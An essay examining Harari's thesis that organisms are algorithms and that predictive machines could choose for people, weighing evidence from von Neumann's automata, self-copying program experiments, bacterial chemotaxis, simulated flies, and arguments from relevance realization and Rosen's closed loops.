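# Whether Organisms Are Algorithms and Whether Predictive Systems Can Serve Human Preferences Better Than People Do

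## The argument from living algorithms to machines that choose for us

*Homo Deus*, a book about the future of humankind by Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in September 2016. It popularized the argument that living things are algorithms, and that a machine with enough data and computing power can therefore come to know people better than they know themselves. According to this argument, people will end up letting machines choose for them, at first what to read and which road to take, and later what to study and whom to marry.

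This argument involves three questions from different fields. The first is whether an animal is an algorithm, which belongs to theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind. The second is how well software predicts a person's choices, which is a matter of measurement. The third is whether the predicted choice would be good for that person, an old problem in ethics and welfare economics. Evidence on one question is often irrelevant to the others.

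### Choosing a flight

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose a woman in London flies to Madrid most months and needs to buy a ticket for Friday.

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output and that any suitable device could carry out. "Take Friday's flights, remove those that land after nine in the evening, sort the rest by price, and return the cheapest" is an algorithm. A phone or a clerk with a pencil could carry it out and get the same result.

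The woman's preference is her ranking of the flights, which can be identified in more than one way. On her last five trips she booked the 6 a.m. departure, which was the cheapest. Her revealed preference is the ranking an observer would infer from those bookings. When the booking site asks, she says she likes to leave after breakfast, which is her stated preference. If she considered how much a ruined Friday matters to her, she might decide that the later flight is worth another forty pounds. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed and careful thought like this.

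A predictive system is software that estimates, from data, what a person will choose, say or like. Given her five bookings, it would predict the 6 a.m. flight and would probably be right, but somebody still has to choose. She might turn to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and that can answer questions and act on instructions. She types that she needs to be in Madrid on Friday and would rather not get up too early. If the system lists three flights and she picks one, she has taken advice. If it picks the flight and pays for it, she has delegated, which means letting a system make and carry out a choice.

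### From the baboon to the marriage proposal

In *Homo Deus*, a lecture with the same title as his book, Harari (2017) summed up more than a century of research in the life sciences "in just three words, organisms are algorithms". His definition of an algorithm is looser than the one above. A review of the book in the online journal Public Discourse quotes it as "a methodical set of steps" for making calculations, resolving problems and reaching decisions.

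He explains the claim with a story about a baboon that sees a tree with bananas on it and a lion nearby. The baboon has to weigh the chance of starving without the fruit against the chance that the lion will catch it. It needs data on how many bananas there are and how ripe they are, whether the lion is asleep or hungry, and how fast it can run. Its senses take in the data, and its brain and nervous system weigh them in a split second. The baboon experiences the result as a feeling, which is courage if the odds favour a dash for the tree and fear if they do not. On this account, feelings are "biochemical algorithms" that natural selection has tuned over millions of years.

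The next step in the argument is that the material of the calculator makes no difference. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the book, gives the example of an abacus, on which two beads plus two beads make four whether the frame is wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never match. He uses this to argue that no human skill is permanently safe from automation. It gives much less support to the claim that machines can predict what a person will choose. A machine that could do anything a person can do would still need many facts about a particular traveller to predict what she will book on Friday.

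Harari expects data to supply those facts. He uses "humanism" to mean the belief that human feelings and free choices are the highest authority, so the voter knows best and the customer is always right. He thinks science has undercut this belief, because nature contains only deterministic processes, random processes and mixtures of the two, and none of these is freedom. He still grants that following one's feelings was good advice as long as no outsider could do better. The Soviet secret police could follow a citizen everywhere and record every conversation, but they lacked the biological knowledge and computing power to understand what was happening inside that person. Harari claims that companies such as Google and Amazon will soon have both.

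Harari's examples move from small choices to large ones. Amazon recommends books based on a reader's past likes and statistics about millions of other readers. The Kindle records which pages a person reads slowly and where they stop reading; with sensors on the body, it could also record how each sentence affects their blood pressure. Drivers who once trusted their instinct at a junction learn from a few traffic jams to trust Google Maps. In Harari's imagined future, a man whose boyfriend wants either to marry or to separate asks Google, which has read his emails and tracked his heart rate on every date. Google recommends marriage with a probability of 87 per cent. It also predicts that he will dislike the advice, because his inherited algorithm gives good looks a weight of 30 per cent when their true effect on a lasting relationship is 11 per cent. These figures are invented for the story.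 Harari says Google need not be perfect for any of this, only "better than the average human", who makes terrible mistakes about study and marriage.

### The argument in five steps

Harari argues mostly in stories like these. Laid out as a chain of claims, the argument looks like this:

1. Organisms are algorithms.
2. So anyone with enough data can predict what a person will do.
3. Machines will predict a person's preferences better than the person does.
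4. Satisfying those predicted preferences serves the person.
5. So the person should let the machine choose.

Predicting people from data does not require that they be algorithms. Amazon's recommendations work, when they do, because readers who liked one book tend to like certain others, and an insurer can forecast car accidents with no theory of what a driver is. Harari ties the two ideas more closely, warning in the lecture that "all this depends on the idea" that science is learning to hack the human mind. That is true of the most ambitious thing he describes, a machine that reads from the body *why* somebody feels as they do, but not of forecasting what somebody will buy. Nor does the fact that a process follows exact steps guarantee that it can be predicted, since a forecaster may lack the input or have no quicker way to the result than running the steps.

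The third claim is a comparison, so it can hold even where systems predict preferences poorly, provided that people predict their own tastes even worse. But what Harari compares changes from one example to the next. Google Maps forecasts traffic for a driver who has already said where she wants to go, so it does not predict a preference. In the newspaper essay *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) wrote that important medical decisions increasingly rest on the calculations of computers that know patients better than the patients know themselves. He cited the actress Angelina Jolie, who felt healthy, learned from a genetic test that she carried a dangerous mutation, and had a double mastectomy. The test showed her risk of cancer but did not predict what she wanted. Of the cases above, only the bookshop clearly involves predicting a preference, and it has the lowest stakes.

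In the marriage example, Google predicts that the man will dislike its advice and that the marriage will go well, and it acts on the second prediction despite the first. The story is meant to show how well a machine could serve someone, yet the machine overrides the preference it has predicted. A defender can reply that it satisfies a deeper preference for a happy life with someone, and that may be right. But that is a claim about what he would prefer on reflection, which is much harder to infer from a person's record than their next purchase.

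Whether people benefit when a system satisfies their predicted preferences is a question about welfare, and it would be the same question if a spouse or a butler made the prediction. For example, a system that books the traveller to Madrid on the 6 a.m. flight has predicted her choice correctly, but she may be no better off for taking it.

Someone could accept the first four claims and still reject the conclusion. Advice might bring most of the benefit while leaving the decision to the person, who may value the autonomy of making it. The machine's owner may also want something other than the customer's good. In his 2017 talk *Homo Deus* at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Harari remarked that by the last page of *War and Peace* Amazon would know "how to press your emotional buttons", and a company can use that knowledge to sell as easily as to serve. Conversely, someone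 could sensibly let a machine choose without holding any view about organisms. A busy traveller might delegate her flights to a system that chooses slightly worse than she would, because it saves her an hour.

### Dataism, and how far Harari believes it

Harari calls the outlook that accepts this whole chain of reasoning dataism. The columnist David Brooks had used the word in *The New York Times* in 2013, before Harari's book appeared. At the Carnegie Council, Harari said that dataism "invests authority in data", and that its central idea is that enough data, especially biometric data, and enough computing power will yield an algorithm that "knows you better than you know yourself". The book also describes a grander version. In a passage that the study guide LitCharts reproduces, the universe "consists of data flows" and the worth of anything lies in its contribution to data processing.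 In another, which the blog Afflictor excerpts, "information flow" is the supreme value of this new religion and human beings are mere tools for spreading it. This version fits poorly with the modest one. Someone who asks a machine for help because it will serve her better still treats her own good as the purpose, which a strict dataist would not do.

Harari mostly reports dataism as a creed that is gaining ground. In *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, an interview about the book, he said that he was not calling dataism good, and that there was a fair chance that the algorithms' supreme authority would turn out to be "just a myth". He thought people would believe in it anyway and hand over authority voluntarily. That is a prediction about what people will do, and it could come true even if the case for doing it is bad. The "should" in the last of the five steps is therefore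 the dataist's, while Harari himself mostly writes "will". He qualified even that, telling the Carnegie Council that he was describing possibilities, "not forecasts".

Harari also hedges his premise that organisms are algorithms. He closed the lecture that reduced biology to those three words by warning that science is very far from understanding the brain, and that it may turn out that "organisms aren't algorithms after all". The book ends with three questions. The first is "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" The second asks whether intelligence or consciousness is more valuable, and the third asks what will happen to society when unconscious but highly intelligent algorithms know people better than they know themselves. The reviewer in Public Discourse found the first question baffling, because Harari had spent the book presenting its answer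 as settled science and had given readers no serious reason to doubt it. The complaint is partly fair. Harari clearly distances himself from dataism's values, but the excerpt on the useless class presents "organisms are algorithms" as the first principle of "the current scientific answer", rather than as a dataist's opinion.

Harari has since answered the question about consciousness. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, he calls consciousness "far more important and valuable than intelligence" and says that computers, as far as anyone knows, have none. *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, focuses less on what machines can learn about people than on how machines can act. It treats AI as an agent that can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, which no printing press or radio could do.

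### Two early criticisms

Early reviewers objected that Harari had treated a metaphor as a fact. The writer David Berlinski made the sharpest case in the review journal Inference (2018). He argued that emotions are not algorithms if the concept of an algorithm is made precise, and that if it is left vague, "the claim is pointless". An algorithm can move from one machine to another, but nobody can feel another person's stubbed toe. An algorithm can also exist without ever running, whereas an emotion has to be felt to exist. He also argued that when a scientist describes a biochemical reaction step by step, this shows only that the reaction can be described that way.

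Harari's defenders can answer part of this by saying that fear is what happens when a body carries out a certain algorithm, and that a particular run of a program cannot move to another machine either. On this view, organisms implement algorithms, which means that they physically carry out the steps. This revised claim avoids the problem of the stubbed toe, but it is more demanding because someone has to specify the steps. Harari doesn't specify them in the baboon story. He lists the inputs (bananas, lion, hunger) and the outputs (courage or fear) and calls whatever lies between them a calculation. His other illustration has the same gap. He describes a vending machine that follows a fixed routine to make a cup of tea, and adds that the man who presses the button and drinks the tea is an algorithm too. Nobody has written out the man's routine, as an engineer can do for the machine's.

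The other early criticism concerns whether scientists actually hold this view. Harari told his lecture audience that it was "more and more the dominant view" in biology and computer science, and in the book he credits the conclusion to the life sciences as a whole. *A Big History of the Future*, a review in the Sydney Review of Books, answered that "only Harari has ever made that claim", as far as the reviewer could tell. The reviewer thought the idea probably came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described natural selection as an algorithmic process, and noted that Harari cites neither Dennett nor anyone else. He also argued that even if evolution works like an algorithm, it does not follow that the creatures it produces are algorithms.

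The reviewer is right about the missing citations and the slip, but "only Harari" goes too far. The mathematician John von Neumann and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas have both treated life as a kind of computation, while the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues deny that organisms are algorithms, so there is no scientific consensus. Berlinski could quote the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan on the brain, the organ that matters most to Harari's argument. Jordan said in 2014 that nobody knew what algorithms lay behind perceiving, remembering and acting. But he assumed that such algorithms exist, which is what the two camps dispute.

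## The case that living things compute

The claim that organisms are algorithms can mean at least three things, which need different kinds of evidence. The weakest is that an algorithm can simulate an organism, that is, calculate what it will do. A program whose output matched measurements of the organism would support this claim. The match would reveal little about what the organism is, since forecasters simulate hurricanes and nobody concludes that a hurricane is a program.

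A stronger claim is that organisms implement computations, meaning they carry out the steps themselves. To establish this, researchers must specify the steps, find the parts of the organism that carry them out, and show that tampering with a part changes the behaviour in the way those steps imply. A model that only matches the organism's output is not enough, because two devices can reach the same result by different steps.

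The strongest claim is that an organism is nothing more than an algorithm. If that were true, anything that carried out the same steps would have everything that matters about the organism, and the organism's materials, growth and need for food would be incidental. Evidence about a single mechanism could not establish this, because the claim covers the whole organism. Harari's phrase "organisms are algorithms" is most naturally read as this claim, but nearly all the evidence bears on the two weaker ones.

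### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Much of the modern case goes back to a lecture that John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1948, five years before the discovery of DNA's double helix. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he started from the puzzle of how organisms reproduce with no loss of complexity. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to act on that description, so machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves.

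His solution extended an idea of the logician Alan Turing, who had shown that one "universal" machine can do the work of any other computing machine if it receives a description of that machine on a tape. Von Neumann wanted a machine whose output was other machines. He imagined it floating in a reservoir of spare parts and working like this:

1. A constructor reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes out of the floating parts.
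2. A copier duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
3. A controller first sets the constructor to work, then has the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate into the newly built machine and releases it.
4. If the instruction describes the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the new machine is a complete replica with its own instruction, and it can begin again.

The copier prevents an infinite regress. An instruction tape that had to describe itself would need to contain a description of that description, and so on, but a copier can duplicate a tape without needing a description of it. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, emphasizes that the machine therefore uses the same tape in two ways, decoding it to build the body and copying it without interpreting it for the offspring. This makes evolution possible, because descendants inherit copying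 errors in the tape but not damage to the body. Von Neumann considered replication alone trivial, since crystals do it. He wanted to find the least organization that would let machines evolve into more complex ones.

*Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines* (Al-Hashimi, 2023) matches the tape, constructor and copier to molecules that biologists identified later, but the controller has no equally clear counterpart.

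| Part of the machine | What it does | Counterpart in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tape | Describes the machine | DNA, which the cell transcribes into messenger RNA for reading |
| Constructor | Builds what the tape describes | The ribosome, which strings amino acids together into proteins |
| Copier | Duplicates the tape | DNA polymerase |
| Controller | Puts the operations in order | No single molecule; many regulatory proteins share the job |

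The match is striking but loose. Von Neumann himself thought a gene probably held only "general pointers, general cues" rather than a complete description. As Rocha points out, a gene lists amino acids, and physics then folds the chain into a working protein without further instructions. The ribosome is also not a universal constructor, since it makes only proteins. A new cell gets its first membrane and ribosomes ready-made from its parent.

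Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that von Neumann had essentially proved that anything that replicates must be a computer. That goes too far, because von Neumann showed only that one computing design is sufficient for replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, discuss cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. Some small patterns on such grids, known as Langton's loops, copy themselves but can't run arbitrary computations. Cotler and his co-authors also built an automaton that can run any computation but in which no pattern can replicate non-trivially, because its computing units halt whenever they meet. Computing and reproducing therefore don't always occur together, even though living cells do both.

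### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Von Neumann designed his machine by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), a Google team including Agüera y Arcas and Alakuijala asked whether self-copying could arise without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, using a tiny programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result, and split it again. The instructions could overwrite the programs themselves, so running a pair often changed both halves. Nothing in the set-up rewarded a program for copying itself.

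The team detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed. A soup full of copies compresses much better than the frequencies of its individual bytes would suggest, whereas random bytes do not. By this measure, self-copying programs took over the soup in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. When the team stopped the runs after 128 epochs, it found only three takeovers in 1,000, so lucky starting bytes could not explain the result. Takeovers were just as common without random mutation. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, nothing took over even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the team could write by hand in that language was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

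The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs interacted and modified themselves. A follow-up by members of the same group undercuts that explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual self-copiers and measured how long the first one took to appear. In the soup, it appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing programs uniformly at random took 29 million, but when half of the bytes drawn were instructions, it took only 450,000. Interaction was therefore no better at finding self-copiers than well-tuned random sampling, though they still needed it to spread. Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of both papers, acknowledged in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab that the complexity in the soup is no greater than random selection can produce.

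The experiment also leaves out half of von Neumann's machine. Cotler and colleagues observe that programs like these copy a description, while the interpreter that reads and executes it belongs to the fixed laws of their world. A cell, by contrast, has to make its own ribosomes. The programs also need no food and have no body to maintain. The experiment shows that self-copying can arise easily in some worlds that already compute, but not whether chemistry is such a world. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs interacted more often if they solved polynomial problems. Copying and problem-solving then emerged together, but this time the experimenters had chosen what counted as success.

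### "Everything alive is a computer"

Agüera y Arcas (2025) builds on these results in *What is Intelligence?* to argue that "everything alive is a computer". He means that replication and evolution are computational processes, not that organisms are digital. He also argues that intelligence, which he equates with prediction, can exist in any material that supports the right behaviour.

Agüera y Arcas's best evidence is the genetic code. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an essay adapted from the book, he says that DNA is literally a program, because the ribosome follows rules such as "if the next instruction is the codon CGA, then add an arginine". He grants that cells compute very differently from laptops. A human body has some 300 quintillion ribosomes working in parallel, and random jostling drives all their movements. But many ordinary algorithms also use randomness, and modern AI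 depends on parallel processing, so neither feature rules out that cells compute.

This is a good argument that cells implement some computations. The claim that whole organisms compute depends more on how life is defined. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett, in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that he defines life as "a self-modifying computational state of matter" that can grow, repair itself and reproduce, passing on its traits. Every organism computes under that definition, but someone who doubts that organisms compute will want a reason to accept the definition. He told the Poggio Lab that the theory still needs work to become mathematically rigorous.

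### How a bacterium compares present with past

The swimming of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is one of the clearest cases of a whole organism's behaviour following a procedure. The cell swims in fairly straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which turns it by 68 degrees on average in a thin liquid, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. To find food, it changes how often it tumbles.

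Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, exposed tethered cells to controlled changes in chemical concentration. They found that the cells gave a positive weight to the past second and a negative weight to the three seconds before it, and responded to the difference. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Average the concentration of the attractant over the past second.
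2. Average it over the three seconds before that.
3. Subtract the older average from the newer one.
4. If the result is clearly positive, make a tumble less likely than usual. Otherwise keep the usual chance.
5. Tumble or keep swimming, according to that chance.
6. Go back to step 1.

If the older average is 10 units and the newer one is 12, the difference is 2 and the cell tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays at 12, the difference soon falls to zero and tumbling returns to its normal rate. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the food without a map of where it is.

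Biologists know which molecules do this. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how an attractant binds to the cell's receptors and inhibits an enzyme called CheA. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble, so inhibiting CheA leads to longer runs. The memory consists of methyl groups on the receptors. One enzyme adds them and another removes them, gradually returning the receptors to their earlier activity, and this lag gives the cell a record of the last few seconds. Segall and her colleagues tested mutants that could neither add nor remove methyl groups. The mutants still responded to the past second much as normal cells did, but they no longer compared it with earlier seconds.

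That result is good evidence that the bacterium implements the procedure, because breaking the memory disables the step that needs it. But the numbered steps idealize a continuous, noisy process. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that one or two differential equations often capture the signalling that controls the cell's movement, while the most detailed models use up to 158. Biologists can therefore describe the computation at several levels of detail. The procedure also does not cover how the cell builds its flagella, obtains energy or divides.

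### Simulated cells and simulated flies

Whole-cell models are meant to cover the rest of what a cell does. They calculate the cell's state through time from the chemical and physical interactions inside it. The first one simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very few genes. According to the review *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, the model's developers simulated 128 cells, and the results agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression.

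More recent work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose synthetic genome has only 493 genes. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a model of its metabolism, gene expression and growth over a cell cycle that broadly reproduced experimental findings. The work also identified 30 essential genes of unknown function. Researchers later assigned functions to all 452 protein-coding genes, relying partly on predicted protein structures. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents a model built for physical detail, with 7,193 proteins, but it is about half the real cell's diameter and includes only those small molecules for which modellers already had parameters. Simulation therefore works only for selected properties, even in the simplest known bacterium.

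For animals, the most advanced work is on fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in September 2026, two years after other researchers had mapped a female's brain. Such a wiring diagram, or connectome, does not show how the circuits operate. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu Yue, 2026), a Chinese news report from a neuroscience meeting, describes a team that connected mapped nerve cells to all 96 leg muscles of a digital fly. When the researchers prompted it to walk left or right, cells that help adjust a fly's gait became active in patterns like those in living flies.

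The company Eon Systems had already attracted attention in March with a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulation has 139,255 neurons but no rules for changing the connections between them, so it cannot form memories. After the male map came out, programmers posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, found that most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

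In any case, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has captured the fly's own computation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the model reveals nothing about either animal. Matching the activity of particular nerve cells, as the team at the meeting did, is better evidence.

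### Whether everything computes

One philosophical objection to the claim that living things compute is that anything implements any computation, given suitable labels. Hilary Putnam argued for a version of this in *Representation and Reality* (1988). John Searle suggested in his 1990 lecture "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in its moving molecules would match the program's structure.

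A stone warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If an observer labels the first and third states "run" and the second and fourth "tumble", the stone's history matches a program that alternates between "run" and "tumble". If such a match is enough to implement a program, then *E. coli* implements its procedure only in the sense that the stone does, and the claim that organisms compute is trivially true.

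David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. The bacterium would have tumbled sooner if the concentration had not risen, but nothing in the stone corresponds to that. Chalmers found that very simple programs were still too easy to implement, so he also required that when a program's state has several components, each corresponds to a separate part of the physical system. To address the same problem, Cotler and colleagues propose that the translation between physical states and symbols must be simpler than the computation credited to the system. The stone fails this test because the observer has to work through the program first to know which label to attach next.

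Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) adds that a system computes only if it has the function of transforming its inputs by a rule that does not depend on what they are made of. A stone has no function, and a stomach's function depends on the chemistry of food, so neither computes.

These replies succeed against the claim that everything computes everything. Chemotaxis passes Chalmers's test, since experimenters have varied the inputs and disabled the memory, and the cells' responses matched the procedure. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2020) takes the sweeping view that all physical change is computation, which the replies do not support. On that view organisms compute, but so does the stone, so calling a baboon a computer would tell us nothing about baboons.

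### What follows if the material makes no difference

Harari argues that because an abacus gives the same answer whatever it is made of, machines can in principle match anything organisms do. This is right about the results of computations, since any universal computer can emulate any other if it has enough time and memory. But emulation can take an enormous amount of computation. Agüera y Arcas recounts that when programmers first ran von Neumann's self-reproducing machine on a computer in 1994, it took 63 billion time steps to copy itself once.

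By 1948, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealized neurons can produce any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously. In the discussion after a lecture that year, von Neumann said he suspected that a network built from such a description of the nervous system would be much larger than the real one, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He thought the real problem was to find a network that would fit inside a skull and run on the body's power supply. He also thought that people could probably describe the nervous system's outward functions within 10 or 20 years. But he doubted that anyone could precisely define a general ability such as seeing visual analogies, because the simplest definition might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

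Faster, more parallel computers have since made large neural networks practical, and those networks now do many things that once required a person. They are much better evidence than the abacus for Harari's conclusion about human skills, because they show what machines of affordable size can do. They also make his premise that people are algorithms less important, because a machine can match a person's performance by quite different steps.

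The abacus argument fails for activities whose point is a physical product. A clerk with a table of the genetic code can work out which protein a gene specifies, but he produces letters on paper, while a ribosome produces the protein. Similarly, a computer could weigh the lion against the bananas and reach the baboon's decision without being hungry. The difference may not matter to an employer who only needs good decisions, but it counts against the claim that the baboon is nothing more than an algorithm, because the baboon also gets hungry and has to eat.

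## The case that living things are not algorithms

Some biologists and philosophers argue that an animal has to work out what matters before it can calculate anything, and that no algorithm could do this completely. Harari's example gives a baboon a clearly defined problem, with a banana tree, a lion and a distance to run. But the savannah also contains clouds, insects, birdsong and shadows, and a baboon that has just eaten may hardly notice the tree.

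Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the most detailed version of the argument. They borrow a contrast between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because its rules fix every possible position, move and goal. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and often misleading, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. "Relevance realization" is their name for turning such a world into a definite problem. The argument runs like this:

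1. An algorithm works only on a well-defined problem, inside a frame that somebody has given it.
2. An organism must find out what is relevant before it has a well-defined problem.
3. No algorithm can do all of that finding out.
4. Organisms, from bacteria to people, do it anyway.
5. So the agency and cognition of organisms, which depend on it, are not fundamentally computation.

### Whether an algorithm can find what is relevant

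The argument depends on the claim that no algorithm can find out what is relevant. Jaeger and his co-authors point out that relevance depends on the animal and the moment. Water is as thick as syrup to a paramecium, which drills its way through, but not to a porpoise. Relevant things have no property in common, so nobody can write a rule that picks them out everywhere. An algorithm could search for the right way to frame its problem, but it would first need limits on that search, and setting those limits is another framing problem, and so on without end. Jaeger and his co-authors add in a footnote that if a programmer supplied several frames and a rule for choosing among them, the result would only be one larger frame.

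These arguments make it plausible that no procedure finds what is relevant in every situation. But organisms don't either, as a moth circling a lamp shows. An animal only needs a procedure that works often enough in the kind of place where its ancestors lived, and these arguments don't rule that out. Evolution can also stop the regress by building in a starting point.

Jaeger and his co-authors compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. They suggest that if even mathematics resists complete formalization, it should not be surprising that the world does too. Extending Gödel's result to organisms is an analogy, so they have argued for their crucial premise but not proved it.

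The bacterium is a particularly awkward case for their argument. They count its swimming towards food as relevance realization, but also call it an "evolved automatism" that its ancestors acquired through endless trial and error. The bacterium inherits receptors for certain chemicals and a procedure for responding to them. Natural selection seems to have supplied its frame, much as a programmer supplies the frame for a program.

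People are a better case, since they often change their minds about what the problem is. But software now does something similar. When the traveller to Madrid types that she would rather not get up too early, she has not given a departure time, but a language model can still turn her remark into a definite search. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) held that algorithms cannot use common sense or deal with ambiguity. This has not held up as a claim about performance. Jaeger can reply that the model's training data and objective fixed in advance how it frames problems, so it only mimics understanding. But that reply is about where a frame comes from, and it does not limit what a machine can do for the traveller.

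### Organisms that make themselves

Jaeger thinks the source of the frame matters because organisms have goals of their own. He bases this claim about organisms on self-production, or autopoiesis, a concept the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. A cell's metabolism makes its proteins, nucleic acids and fats, and the fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which these molecules fold and fit together. The cell also makes its membrane, which keeps that fluid stable by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, and the cell dies if they stop renewing one another. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter flows through it, but it doesn't make the wick it needs to burn.

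According to Jaeger, this gives even a bacterium one goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for the bacterium itself. A program "always acts on behalf of an agent", because people supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. He considers "rewards" in machine learning a metaphor, since the program has nothing to lose.

Organisms and programs do come to exist in different ways, but it is less clear whether this gives organisms goals in a richer sense. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, University of Sussex, 2026) describes theorists who accept self-production but consider the apparent purposes of simple organisms an illusion of the observer. On that view, a cell is blind machinery that happens to keep itself going. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also pose a dilemma for anyone who says that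 organisms evaluate their surroundings. If evaluating consists of mechanical changes inside the organism, an algorithm can apparently describe it. If it involves something more, somebody has to explain where that comes from. Jaeger and his co-authors insist that their account needs no new physical laws, which makes the dilemma hard for them to avoid.

Even if organisms have goals of their own, they might pursue them by following algorithms, because where a goal comes from doesn't determine how an organism pursues it.

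### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to base a mathematical proof on self-production. In *Life Itself* (1991) he used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a thing or brings about a change, as a sculptor makes a statue. In a cell, an enzyme is the efficient cause of the reaction it speeds up. Rosen held that an organism takes in matter and energy from outside but contains the efficient causes of everything it makes. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation".

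A workshop can illustrate Rosen's idea. One machine, the cutter, turns sheet metal into parts. The cutter wears out, so a second machine, the repairer, uses the parts to build new cutters. The repairer wears out too, and a third machine to rebuild it would itself need rebuilding. Rosen solved this problem by having the cutter also rebuild the repairer from the parts it makes, so that everything except the sheet metal is made inside the workshop.

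Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct how Rosen got from this loop to the conclusion that organisms are not "mechanisms", his word for systems that a computer can simulate completely:

1. Suppose that the loop is a mechanism. Then a list of the states of its parts describes it completely, and the whole is the sum of those parts.
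2. The cutter has two jobs. Suppose that a separate part does each one.
3. The repairer must now make both parts of the cutter, so it must also split in two. At least one of its halves then has no maker, and splitting the machines further never closes the loop.
4. Suppose instead that a single part of the cutter does both jobs. Rosen ruled this out, because he thought that every function in a machine sits in a part of its own.
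5. Both options fail, so the loop is not a mechanism.

Chu and Ho reject Rosen's assumption that each function in a machine has its own part. They imagine two identical grids of simple cells, with a small machine running on one while the other is idle. A cell on the busy grid helps turn the machine's input into its output, but it would stop doing so if the machine ran on the other grid instead. The cell's function depends on what the rest of the grid is doing, so it can't be located in that cell alone. Everyday computers also contradict Rosen's assumption, since the same circuit may add up a bill and work out where to print the total on the screen. If machines can share functions among parts, Rosen's loop does not distinguish organisms from machines.

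Aloisius Louie, a mathematical biologist and former student of Rosen's, declared this criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) answer his objections in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie argued that no example can contradict a theorem Rosen had proved. They replied that a sound counterexample would show that the proof was faulty, and that in any case they had only examined Rosen's own simplest diagram of a machine. Louie also said that they had defined "mechanism" wrongly, by treating a property that all mechanisms have as though only mechanisms had it. They answered that their argument needs only the part he accepts, that all mechanisms have the property. He also accused them of misdrawing the closed loop, but they said that their diagram matched Rosen's and that their argument did not depend on its details.

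Chu and Ho make the stronger case, because Louie's objections don't address the assumption they attacked. They claim only that Rosen has not ruled out a living computer, not that they have shown one is possible. Louie has a deeper defence of Rosen's conclusion, which rests on circular definition. In Rosen's loop, the cutter makes the repairer and the repairer makes the cutter. In *Topology and life redux*, Louie and Kercel (2007) argue that such descriptions are inherently ambiguous, that computation forbids ambiguity, and that computational descriptions therefore miss what matters about life. But programmers routinely write functions that call one another, and Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) expressed Rosen's loop in lambda calculus, a formal language for computable functions.

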